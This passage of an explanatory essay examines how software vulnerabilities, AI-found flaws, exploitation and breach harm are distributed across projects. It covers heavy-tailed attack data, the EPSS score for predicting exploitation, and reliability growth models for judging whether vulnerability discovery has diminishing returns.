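The argument is plausible, and it fits the second row of the table, where the neglected project has more vulnerabilities left to find. APNIC reports a similar view from the FIRST forecasters, who say many open-source projects are only now receiving sustained scrutiny. But one project's experience doesn't show how common this pattern is, and Maganti had unusual advantages. Google pays him to maintain the code, and another team ran the scans and seems to have filtered out the obvious noise. He says most open-source projects cannot afford a dedicated scanning team. So AI may extend the search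 mainly to neglected projects that have a sponsor.

If Maganti's argument holds widely, the vulnerabilities found should become less concentrated in famous projects. The CVE data for 2026 do not clearly show this, since Chrome, the Linux kernel, Microsoft and Oracle were all among the six issuers behind most of the increase. The data are also a poor test, because Maganti can release most of his fixes on the normal schedule without hurrying out a CVE record. Scanning could therefore spread to projects like his while adding few records to the catalogue.

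### What happens when one tool searches every project?

Static analysers, which check code for suspicious patterns without running it, can avoid the problem of some projects being searched harder than others because they apply the same rules to every project. But a warning may not point to a real flaw, let alone a vulnerability.

In *A Static Analysis of Popular C Packages in Linux*, Ruohonen, Saddiqa and Sierszecki (2024) ran the GCC compiler's built-in analyser on 3,538 packages from Gentoo, a version of Linux. They left out the kernel and counted only warnings linked to known types of security weakness. The analyser gave no such warnings for 89% of the packages, while a single package, a set of chat services called anope, accounted for 40% of the 33,817 warnings.

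That extreme figure may be unreliable, because the three packages with the most warnings (anope, a physics library from CERN and a library for handling Unicode text) consist largely of C++ code. This analyser was designed for C, so many of their warnings may be false. The ranking is also very different from Debian's. None of the top 15 packages was generally security-critical, with the possible exception of OpenLDAP, a directory server. Years of searching may have cleaned up the critical software, or these warnings may be a poor guide to vulnerabilities.

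A much larger scan found far less concentration at the very top. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021), in *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, ran the analyser Bandit on 197,726 packages from the main public collection of Python software. Bandit flagged 749,864 issues, an average of nearly four per package, but 54% of packages had none. If the issues had been distributed at random, only about 2% of packages would have had none. Among packages with at least one issue, the median was three and the average about eight.

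Only five Python packages had more than a thousand issues each, and together they held between 1% and 2% of the total. These counts partly reflect repetition. The package with the most issues had 2,589, all for code that silently ignores errors. The second-ranked package included many libraries written by other people.

In this study's statistical model, the expected number of issues grows with the number of lines of code raised to the power 0.748. A package ten times as long would then have about 5.6 times as many issues, or 44% fewer per line. Length predicted individual packages' counts poorly, so differences in size explain only a small part of the unevenness. The longest files in the Eclipse data also had more defects but fewer per line.

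### How are AI finds spread across projects?

Anthropic's programme comes closer to counting real vulnerabilities, because outside security firms check many of the findings. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, or about 7.5 per project. The dashboard does not give the full count for each project, so it is unclear whether a few projects had hundreds each.

It does name the project for every public CVE record. Counting these gives 95 records in 42 projects:

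| Project | Public CVE records |
|---|---|
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | 13 |
| LibreOffice (office suite) | 12 |
| FreeRDP (remote desktop software) | 12 |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | 7 |
| ClamAV and FreeBSD | 3 each |
| Nine other projects | 2 each |
| Twenty-seven other projects | 1 each |

Three projects have 39% of these records, and the top eight, about a fifth of the projects listed, have 57%. If each of the 95 records had been equally likely to fall in any of the 680 projects, they would have been spread over about 89 projects, more than twice the actual number. Four findings received two records each, so there are slightly fewer separate findings than records.

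Ranking the codebases by records per line of code would probably give a quite different order. LibreOffice, a complete office suite, has many times as much code as wolfSSL but almost the same number of records. Without knowing how thoroughly Claude searched each one, we can't tell whether wolfSSL has more vulnerabilities per line or was just searched more closely.

The public list is also a selective sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a project's name stays hidden until the period for private repair ends, and that the timing of contact with maintainers depends on how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have. Some maintainers ask for findings that no outside firm has checked, which can raise their project's total. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered several totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated other findings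 of its own.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed vulnerabilities across 113 projects in an earlier version of Anthropic's ledger, an average of 1.79 per project. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 as the number fixed at the time. Both figures depend on how quickly maintainers make repairs as well as on what the scanner found, so this outside count does not settle how concentrated the vulnerabilities are.

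The data also omit projects in which the scanner found nothing. By May 2026, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Some of the projects outside the 680 may have been clean, while others may have had candidates that nobody had yet checked or reported. These two possibilities would have opposite implications for how concentrated vulnerabilities are.

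OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, is another possible source of data. Lbath and colleagues cite 23,907 reports from it but give only the total. Even a breakdown by project would not reflect equal testing effort, because a fuzzer tests only the parts of a program for which someone has written a suitable test.

A proper comparison would need data for every project scanned, including those where no vulnerabilities were found. For each project, researchers would record the number of lines examined, the model and harness, the computing time, the number of candidate vulnerabilities, and how many of those were confirmed, with the same reviewers judging every project. Effort per line would have to be equal, because if every project got the same computing time, the largest codebases would get the shallowest search and look safer than they are. Researchers could then calculate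 vulnerabilities per thousand lines and test whether projects differ by more than chance would explain.

Scanning every project with equal effort would still not guarantee that every flaw had an equal chance of being found. About two-thirds of Anthropic's public CVE records concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. These errors are common in C, while languages like Python largely prevent them. They often make a program crash, so a scanner can confirm them easily. A mistake in the rules about who may read a file causes no crash, so a project with many such mistakes could appear more secure than one written in C. Researchers could roughly correct for this by planting the same number of known flaws of each type in every project and counting how many the scanner finds.

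## Is the harm from vulnerabilities more concentrated than the vulnerabilities themselves?

Harm is almost certainly more concentrated than the vulnerabilities themselves, if we measure it by attacks. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, and a handful of the ones they do use account for nearly all attacks. The sizes of data breaches are also heavy-tailed. The damage from each flaw is harder to measure, because victims often don't know which flaw let the attacker in. The pattern could change now that AI has made exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, much easier to write.

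### How do attackers divide their attention?

*The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* (Allodi, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence. Allodi analysed 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's security software recorded worldwide between July 2009 and December 2012. Symantec linked types of attack to the CVE records of the flaws they targeted, so he could count attacks per flaw. The data came largely from consumers' computers, so he excluded servers, business software and two other categories that such machines represent poorly, leaving 374 flaws in four categories.

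| Software | Flaws attacked | Attacks (millions) | Share of attacks on top 5% of flaws | On top 10% | On top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Office programs and similar | 146 | 3.2 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Browsers | 55 | 0.55 | 68.2% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Plugins, such as Flash Player | 86 | 24.8 | 24% | 31% | 46.9% |

In three of the four categories, a tenth of the flaws drew more than 90% of the attacks. For Windows, the top 5% was only about four flaws. The attacks were far more concentrated than the defects in the telephone systems. Allodi's figures also exclude flaws that nobody attacked, and including them would make the attacks look even more concentrated.

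Plugins were the exception. Allodi found that attacks on Java flaws disclosed before the end of 2009 were less skewed, while attacks on later ones were as skewed as those in the other categories. He suggests that people seldom updated software running in the background, so attacks on many old flaws kept working.

He then applied Clauset and colleagues' test for power laws. The power law passed for Windows, office programs and browsers, but failed for plugins. The fitted values of α for those three were between about 0.3 and 0.6, which imply an infinite mean. A lognormal distribution fitted slightly better in every category, but the difference was statistically significant only for plugins.

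The passes are weak evidence for a power law, and Allodi himself calls the result inconclusive. The fitted tails for those three categories contained only 19 to 64 flaws, too few for the test to rule out a power law reliably. Allodi also says he drew his artificial datasets from the real data rather than from the fitted power law. Those samples share any departure from the power law in the real data, which makes the test easier to pass.

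Allodi explains the skew by arguing that attackers avoid needless work. Someone who already has a reliable exploit that works on many machines gains little from a second one, which takes money or effort to obtain. Attackers should therefore keep using one exploit until it stops working well before moving to another. Allodi checked this against flaws disclosed in 2010 in two programs. In Apple's QuickTime, attacks on a second flaw rose rapidly after attacks on the first had fallen sharply. In Internet Explorer, the lead alternated among three main exploits, and the leading one was usually used in at least ten times as many attacks as the others. These are only two hand-picked programs, so they illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

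Attack counts are also an imperfect measure of harm. Symantec mostly recorded mass attacks on home computers. A single intrusion into a hospital would count as one of 75.7 million attacks, however much damage it did.

### How many flaws do attackers use now?

Newer sources mostly count the flaws that attackers have used at least once, without recording how often. The best-known list comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which calls a flaw a "known exploited vulnerability" if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack.

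This list has grown much more slowly than the number of CVE records. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions between January and November 27, 45% more than the 224 for 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVE records for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. That makes about one addition for every 300 new records, compared with about one for every 200 in 2025.

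Microsoft's monthly updates show an even wider gap. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research group. Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month, but it published 975 in September 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

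*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses VulnCheck's broader list, reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. CVE records grew by 45% over the same time. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

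Google's figures suggest faster growth. Its researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026), so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Attackers do seem to be using more flaws than before, but the exploited share has fallen mostly because of the large number of newly published flaws that they have not used.

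Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, and he found no sign in the data that AI finds are inherently more likely to be attacked. But he compares this rate with a 1.4% figure that is calculated differently, by dividing all newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, by the number of records published in the same six months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of those 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, and that only 191 were attacked no later than a month after publication.

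For flaws published in those six months, the exploited share was thus probably between 0.5% and 1%. Most of the AI finds are probably recent too, so they may have attracted somewhat more attacks than other flaws of the same age. One possible reason is that AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. But 14 cases are too few to be sure, because they are consistent with a true exploited share anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

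It is also early to judge how many AI-found flaws will be exploited. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the major AI bug-hunting programmes only started in April and May, and that evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

### What do the catalogues miss?

Catalogues of exploited flaws give very different totals for the same period. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) listed 239 and put CISA's total at 82. The CISA figure is hard to reconcile with KBY Technologies' count of 324 by late November, unless CISA's additions sped up enormously or Flashpoint counted only some of them.

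CISA's list leaves out many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as bait, and in those six months it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against those machines. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list when Garrity wrote.

The longer lists are also biased, because researchers find attacks where they have sensors. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress websites, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Website management software, mostly WordPress plugins, made up a third of the list. Garrity notes that the number of exploited flaws rose from 2024 at about the time these companies began issuing CVE records for plugins on a large scale. Some of the growth may therefore come from better records of attacks that were already happening.

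Attacks by careful attackers are the hardest to count, since a spy who uses an unknown flaw against three embassies, for example, may leave no evidence that anyone recognises. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 flaws from 2025 that attackers used before a fix was available, but says its count covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed.

A catalogue also gives a flaw one entry whether attackers used it once or a million times. Catalogues can therefore show that few flaws are attacked at all, but not whether a few of those still draw most of the attacks, as they did in Allodi's data. MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026) gives some hints that they do. It describes 50 flaws that VulnCheck singled out from 2025. Each had at least 20 working public exploits and had been used by at least two criminal or state-backed groups.

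### Can anyone predict which flaws attackers will use?

Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit, because they rate what an attack could do, not how likely anyone is to attempt it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the response-team association FIRST, estimates every day the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model was trained on attacks that sensors recorded. The model's inputs include the flaw's age, type and vendor, and whether exploit code is public.

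FIRST compared the two kinds of score on about 139,000 flaws, using an earlier version of EPSS and attacks that sensors recorded in October 2023.

| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of chosen flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Attackers tried to exploit about 2.8% of all the flaws that month, so choosing at random would have been right 2.8% of the time. The severity rule did only slightly better, at 4%. The EPSS rule missed more of the exploited flaws but needed about one-twentieth of the work. The 2.8% is higher than the ratios from the catalogues because it counts flaws of any age with any recorded attempt.

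Datamation's *55 Software Vulnerabilities Reported Every Day* summarises an older Cisco analysis in which about 62% of flaws had a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%, and only 5% had one above 10%. Cisco also found that prioritising flaws with public exploit code was 11 times as effective as going by severity scores.

Public exploit code may be becoming a weaker sign of which flaws attackers exploit. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, but its list of exploited flaws includes only about 420 from that year. VulnCheck says much of the growth in exploit code came from AI-generated material, some of which did not work. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026), Peterson describes checking such code by hand and says the most common reason to reject a submission is that it contains no exploit at all. In remarks reproduced on longform.social, Roytman of Empirical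 Security counts fewer than 3,000 flaws from 2025 with public exploit code. The gap between his count and VulnCheck's suggests that people disagree a good deal about what counts as an exploit.

A more basic limitation of EPSS is that it is trained on past attacks that sensors detected. Its predictions therefore reflect gaps in the sensors' coverage, and they depend on attackers continuing to choose flaws roughly as they did before.

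### Why can a single flaw do so much damage?

Many programs share the same components, so one mistake in a shared component can expose all of them. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, the encryption library that many websites use. It let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that the bug initially affected between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections.

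Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, has one CVE record, just as a flaw in a program with a hundred users would. Its original severity score was 5.0 out of 10, so a team that fixed only flaws rated 7 or higher would have skipped it. The score did not reflect how many websites depended on OpenSSL.

Vlcek gives two more examples in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging library that ran on hundreds of millions of systems. A flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit let attackers into thousands of organisations, with losses in the billions of dollars. He argues that none of these flaws was technically remarkable, and that they were so damaging because of where they were and how easily attackers could reach them.

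Vlcek also says that the value of flaws follows a power law, and points to brokers who pay up to $9 million for a way into a modern smartphone. His company sells AI scanning, so it benefits from this argument. A few top prices can't show how the value of all flaws is distributed, and a price reflects how hard a flaw is to find as well as how much harm it could do.

A simpler reason to expect very skewed harm is that multiplying several skewed factors can produce a result much more concentrated than any of them. The damage from a flaw is roughly the number of exposed systems, times the fraction that attackers break into, times the loss per break-in. Suppose these three factors are independent and each is lognormal with σ = 1. For any one factor, the top fifth of flaws accounts for 56% of the total, and the top 1% for 9%. Multiplying independent lognormal quantities adds the squares of their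 σ values, so the damage has σ = √3, or about 1.73. The top fifth of flaws then accounts for 81% of the damage, and the top 1% for 28%.

The factors are probably not independent. Attackers prefer widely used software, which would concentrate the harm further, though the owners of that software may fix it faster.

Losses per incident are the best documented of the three factors, at least when the loss is personal data. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette studied how many people's records each breach exposed. They found a power-law tail with α of about 0.7. A tail this heavy again has an infinite mean, so the total number of records exposed grows faster than the number of breaches. Twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many records.

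*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analyzed a public list of US data breaches covering about ten years and found that neither their size nor their frequency had risen. Breach sizes fit a lognormal distribution well. Its heavy tail occasionally produces huge breaches by chance, which explained the apparent surge in them. One record-breaking year of losses would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made attacks worse.

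In both studies, a few breaches account for most of the exposed records, but neither study connects the losses to particular flaws. Many breaches start with a stolen password or a lost laptop, and one flaw, like the one in MOVEit, can cause thousands of separate breaches.

### Would cheaper exploits spread attacks across more flaws?

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that attackers leave most serious flaws alone mainly because they lack the time to exploit them. In 2025, about 4,000 flaws received the highest severity rating, 17 times the roughly 240 that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws. If AI can write the exploits, he expects attackers to exploit every flaw they can.

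*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws that vendors had fixed but many users might not yet have patched. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one of those rated unlikely. If such ratings partly measure how much human effort an exploit takes, they will become less reliable as models reduce that effort.

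Chauvin's factor of 17 probably overstates the number of opportunities attackers are missing. He assumes every flaw with the highest rating is usable, but some are in products with few users or on systems outsiders can't reach. CISA's list is also short. VulnCheck's list includes about 420 flaws published in 2025 that attackers had used, which would bring the factor down to between 9 and 10, though not all 420 had the highest rating.

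Allodi's explanation, by contrast, predicts that if one exploit already reaches most of the machines an attacker wants, a second is of little use even if it is free. Talos similarly says of 2026 that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organisations. Attackers also use far fewer flaws than have public exploit code, which suggests that the cost of writing exploits is not the only limit. Xiao and colleagues themselves note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources.

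Counting the new victims an exploit reaches partly reconciles the two views. Suppose an exploit for a little-used product would reach 1,000 new victims, worth $20 each to the attacker. An attacker wouldn't spend $50,000 of an expert's time to earn that $20,000, but would spend $2,000. An exploit for a second flaw in a product the attacker can already break into reaches almost no new victims, so it isn't worth even $2,000 unless the owners have fixed the first flaw. Cheaper exploits should therefore increase the number of products attacked much more than the number of flaws exploited in each product.

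Chauvin expects small and medium-sized targets to suffer most, because attacking them used to be too unprofitable. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such attacks may be close to profitable. In a simulator, two AI agents searched 2,849 recently launched smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Both found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One agent's search cost $3,476, which would leave a profit of about $200, but the same search would be much more profitable if AI prices fell.

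The attack data from 2026 do not yet show the broad shift that Chauvin predicts. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication was flat in the first half of the year, even though exploits had become easier to develop. Google's count rose, however, and its researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into exploits. Most of these figures cover only the first few months after the strongest AI models appeared.

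Allodi's measure, the share of attacks that use the top 5% of exploited flaws, could rise even if attacks spread to more flaws. Suppose attackers had started using another 87 Windows flaws, each only a few times. The number of exploited flaws would have doubled, so the top 5% would have been about nine flaws instead of four, and their share of attacks would have risen from 91% to about 96%. The number of flaws that account for 90% of attacks would have stayed at about four. That number would rise only if the newly exploited flaws drew a substantial share of the attacks, which would make it much riskier to repair only a few flaws.

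## Do reliability growth models predict diminishing returns?

Reliability growth models predict that returns eventually diminish if the program and the search method stay the same. In the best-known models, each extra hour of search finds fewer bugs, on average, than the hour before. In others, called S-shaped models, the rate of finding bugs rises at first and then falls. The models disagree about how many bugs remain once the search has almost stopped finding new ones. Almost none remain if all bugs are equally easy to find, but a tenth or more may remain if some are much harder to find than others. A better search method can also raise the rate again at any time.

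Reliability growth models come from ordinary software testing, in which testers run a program on typical inputs until it fails, programmers fix the defect responsible, and testing continues. Each model is a formula that uses this history to predict future failures. To apply one to scanning, we can count vulnerabilities found instead of failures and let t stand for the amount of search, such as hours of computing, instead of calendar time.

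### The simplest models

Jelinski and Moranda published the oldest of these models in 1972. A program starts with N bugs, each with the same detection rate φ, and programmers fix every bug as soon as it turns up. As Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, set it out, the rate of new finds after n bugs have gone is

φ(N − n)

so each find lowers the rate by the same amount. A given bug escapes a search of length t with probability e^(−φt), which leaves an expected N e^(−φt) bugs in the program. If N is 1,000 and φ is 0.5, each bug has a 39% chance of discovery in the first unit of search, and it takes about 15 units on average to find all thousand.

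The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 has the same expected curve, but its find rate at time t is always φN e^(−φt), however many bugs have turned up so far. Here N is the average of a random total number of bugs. A lucky early streak lowers the later rate in the Jelinski–Moranda model, because fewer bugs remain, but doesn't affect it in the Goel–Okumoto model. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, shows that it is impossible to distinguish the two models from a single history of finds, which is all that most programs have.

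The Musa–Okumoto model has no final total at all. The expected number of finds is

γ ln(1 + t/β)

where γ and β are positive constants. This number grows forever, though more and more slowly. The find rate is γ/(β + t), and each find lowers it by the same percentage rather than the same amount. With γ = 100, for instance, each find lowers the rate by about 1%. Once t is much larger than β, every doubling of the total search brings in about 0.69γ new bugs. No real program has infinitely many bugs, but Miller shows that a model with an infinite number can closely approximate a program with a large finite number.

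### What if some bugs are harder to find?

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, objected to the assumption that all bugs contribute equally to failures. If their rates differ, the bugs that cause the most failures tend to surface first, so early fixes improve a program more than later ones do. His model gives each bug its own detection rate, and the expected number of finds follows in four steps:

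1. Each bug's rate λ comes from a gamma distribution, whose density is b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a). The shape a determines how unequal the rates are, with smaller values meaning more inequality, and b sets the scale. The average rate is a/b, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. A bug with rate λ escapes a search of length t with probability e^(−λt).
3. Multiplying this by the density and adding up over all possible rates gives the chance that a bug of unknown rate escapes. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+t)λ), and the integral comes to (b/(b+t))^a.
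4. The expected number of finds is therefore N[1 − (b/(b+t))^a].

The chance that a bug goes unfound falls as a power of the search time, so the time it takes to find a bug follows a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Although the discovery rates have a light tail, the waiting times have a heavy one because some bugs have rates close to zero. The heavy tail therefore doesn't require any bug to be extraordinarily easy to find.

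The next table compares two programs with 1,000 bugs each and an average detection rate of 0.5. All the rates are equal in one program, and in the other they follow a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 1.

| Units of search so far | Bugs left, equal rates | Finds per unit, equal rates | Bugs left, unequal rates | Finds per unit, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
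| 1 | 607 | 303 | 707 | 177 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.4 | 302 | 14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |

At the start, these programs have indistinguishable find rates. After 100 units of search, the program with unequal rates still has 100 bugs left, but a scanner needs about two units to find each new one. That slow rate could be mistaken for a sign that the code is nearly clean.

The number of bugs in that program fell to a tenth, while the find rate fell to about a thousandth. The find rate falls faster because the remaining bugs are harder to find as well as fewer. At time t their average detection rate is a/(b+t), compared with a/b at the start, and the find rate is this average multiplied by the number of bugs left. Combining the two formulas shows that the find rate is proportional to the number of bugs left to the power 1 + 1/a. With a = 0.5 the power is 3, so halving the number of bugs cuts the find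 rate to an eighth.

This holds for any distribution of rates, not only the gamma. The average rate among the surviving bugs falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates, so it stays constant only if they are all equally hard to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball compare this with natural selection in their 1999 technical report, *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. A faster fox catches the slowest rabbits first, which quickly raises the average speed of those that remain.

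### Can the find history show which model is right?

A wrong model can badly underestimate how many bugs remain. Suppose an analyst follows the program with unequal rates for ten units of search, which should yield about 698 finds, and then fits a Goel–Okumoto curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the constants that make the observed history most probable. The curve would imply that only about 13 bugs were left, when the true number was about 302. A careful analyst would probably notice the poor fit, since the curve would also predict only about five finds per unit at that point, when the actual rate was 14.

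Models that both allow for hard bugs are harder to tell apart. A Littlewood model with 2,000 bugs, a = 0.05 and b = 1 gives about 226 finds in ten units of search. A Musa–Okumoto model with γ = 100 and β = 1 gives about 240. Chance alone would typically move either count by about 15, so the same history could easily fit both, even though the first model has about 1,774 bugs left and the second has no limit on the number of bugs. Miller concludes that data from a finite period cannot sharply separate models with finite totals from those with infinite totals.

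Littlewood's model can be ambiguous even on its own. Barendregt and van Pul describe a dataset for which its likelihood has two peaks. At the higher peak, all the bugs have equal rates and none are left, while at the lower one the rates are unequal and some bugs remain. Two analysts using the same model and data could therefore disagree about whether any bugs remain, if their fitting software stopped at different peaks.

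The gamma distribution is also used mostly for convenience. Barendregt and van Pul call the way Littlewood assigns rates "rather ad hoc", though they note that his model fitted some real datasets better than other models did. In an experiment by Shima, Takada and colleagues, the gamma assumption did not always hold. A model that estimated the rates directly from failure data predicted the number of faults found in their project more accurately.

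### How slowly can the finds decline?

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give a limit that holds however the rates are spread. A bug can contribute to future finds only if it has escaped so far, so a bug with rate λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected find rate at time t. Very easy bugs contribute little because they have probably gone, and very hard ones because the search almost never reaches them. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up all N bugs gives

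expected find rate ≤ N/(et).

For 1,000 bugs, the limit is about 37 finds per unit of search after 10 units and 3.7 after 100. The program with unequal rates was well below the limit at both points, with 14 and 0.5 finds per unit.

By similar reasoning, repeating a search for the same length of time should find at most a quarter of the original bugs, on average. If a bug has probability p of escaping the first search, the chance that it escapes and is then found in the second is p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. Bishop and Bloomfield state the same result for a program with a single defect. Such a program has at least a 75% chance of running without failure for as long again as testers have already run it.

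These limits are useful for planning because they can be calculated from just the amount of search and an estimate of N. But they don't cap the number of bugs left. If a program's only remaining bugs were 1,000 that a scanner could never find, the scanner's find rate would be zero, which is within the limit.

Brady and colleagues argue that large programs tend to stay close to the slowest possible decline, in which the rate of finding bugs is about k/t, where t is the total search so far and k is a constant. The average wait for the next find is then about t/k, so it grows in proportion to the search already done. This happens when bugs are spread evenly over tenfold bands of detection rate, so that as many bugs affect between one test in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as affect between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in total search would then find about 2.3k more bugs,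 much as in the Musa–Okumoto model.

Their argument applies when testers have run many more tests than the program had bugs, but far fewer than the number of possible inputs. It also assumes that k is substantial, which they base on the experience that large systems are hard to debug. In the earlier example with unequal rates, the find rate eventually falls as 1/t^1.5, so it does not have to follow k/t. Finding out whether k/t describes real software requires measuring how often individual bugs cause failures.

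### What did the IBM data show?

The classic measurements come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of design errors in IBM's mainframe software and how often each one caused failures. Such data are rare because most collections of reported faults have no measure of usage; Adams had one because IBM charged customers by how much they used the machines (Jones 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*).

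Adams found the same broad pattern in many products, with rates spread over several orders of magnitude. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing fairly few, frequently triggered defects, which users found early in a product's life. He thought that after a product had been in use for a long time, a typical user was usually better off fixing a defect only once it caused trouble.

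Adams described the spread of rates with a power law, but according to Brady and colleagues, his figures show two slopes. Among the more frequently triggered defects, each tenfold band of rates has about three times as many defects as the next higher band. Among the rarer ones, the bands have about equal numbers, the pattern that produces a find rate of k/t.

A lognormal distribution could also explain the change of slope, because on a logarithmic scale it is a bell curve, which rises towards the middle and is nearly flat at the top. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that Mullen reanalysed the IBM data and found that a lognormal fitted better than the power law. If he is right, the number of defects falls again among the very rarest, so discoveries would eventually decline faster than k/t.

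Mullen estimated σ, which measures the spread of the logarithms of the rates, for five IBM products and got values from 2.56 to 3.51. If the rates follow a lognormal distribution with those values, the 2% of defects triggered most often would cause between 69% and 93% of failures. Fixing them would make the software far more reliable for ordinary users but leave 98% of the defects in place.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest why the spreads are so wide. A program reaches a given piece of code only after taking a series of branches, and the chance of reaching it is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many random factors tend towards a lognormal distribution. They tested the idea on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The number of times each block ran was close to lognormal, and the blocks containing 28 known faults were not detectably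 different from the rest. If σ is known, their limit on the find rate also falls to about a half or a third of N/(et) for σ between 2 and 3.

IBM's failure rates measure how often ordinary use triggers each defect. They may be a poor guide to security searches, because attackers can deliberately trigger code that ordinary users almost never run, and an AI scanner that reads the source code can go directly to it. Some flaws will still be much harder for the scanner to find than others, perhaps because they depend on how several distant parts of the code interact, but there is no particular reason to expect its detection rates to have the same spread as IBM's failure rates.

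### Which assumptions does AI scanning break?

In their basic form, all of these models assume that developers add no new bugs, that they fix every bug perfectly as soon as it is found, and that the search method never changes. Ozment (2007) argues in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* that most work applying such models to vulnerabilities had not met their assumptions, including one about measuring effort and another about discoveries being independent. AI scanning makes some of these problems worse and could ease one of them.

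**New bugs.** Most software keeps changing, and Ozment criticises studies that combined vulnerabilities from successive versions of a web server, which mixed old flaws with newly added ones. One way to avoid this is to trace each flaw to the date it entered the code and count only those present in a particular release, as Ozment did in his own work. AI scanning doesn't add bugs, but developers also use language models to write code, and faster development could introduce flaws more quickly.

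**Repair.** Fixes sometimes fail or cause new problems. Brady and colleagues mention a correction, which they credit to Adams, in which every 100 finds reduce the number of bugs by only 85. With AI scanning, delay is the larger problem. For example, maintainers have patched far fewer flaws than Anthropic has reported. If a scanner ignores flaws it has already reported, its count of new finds will decline as the models predict, even while most of the reported flaws are still in the code. That decline would show that the scanner was running out of unreported flaws, but it would not be evidence of depletion, a real fall in the number of flaws left.

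Bishop and Bloomfield allow for slow correction by assuming that a defect must cause d failures before anyone fixes it, which changes their limit to Nd/(et). If maintainers typically fixed a flaw after its third report, for example, the limit on the rate of reports, including repeats, would be three times as high.

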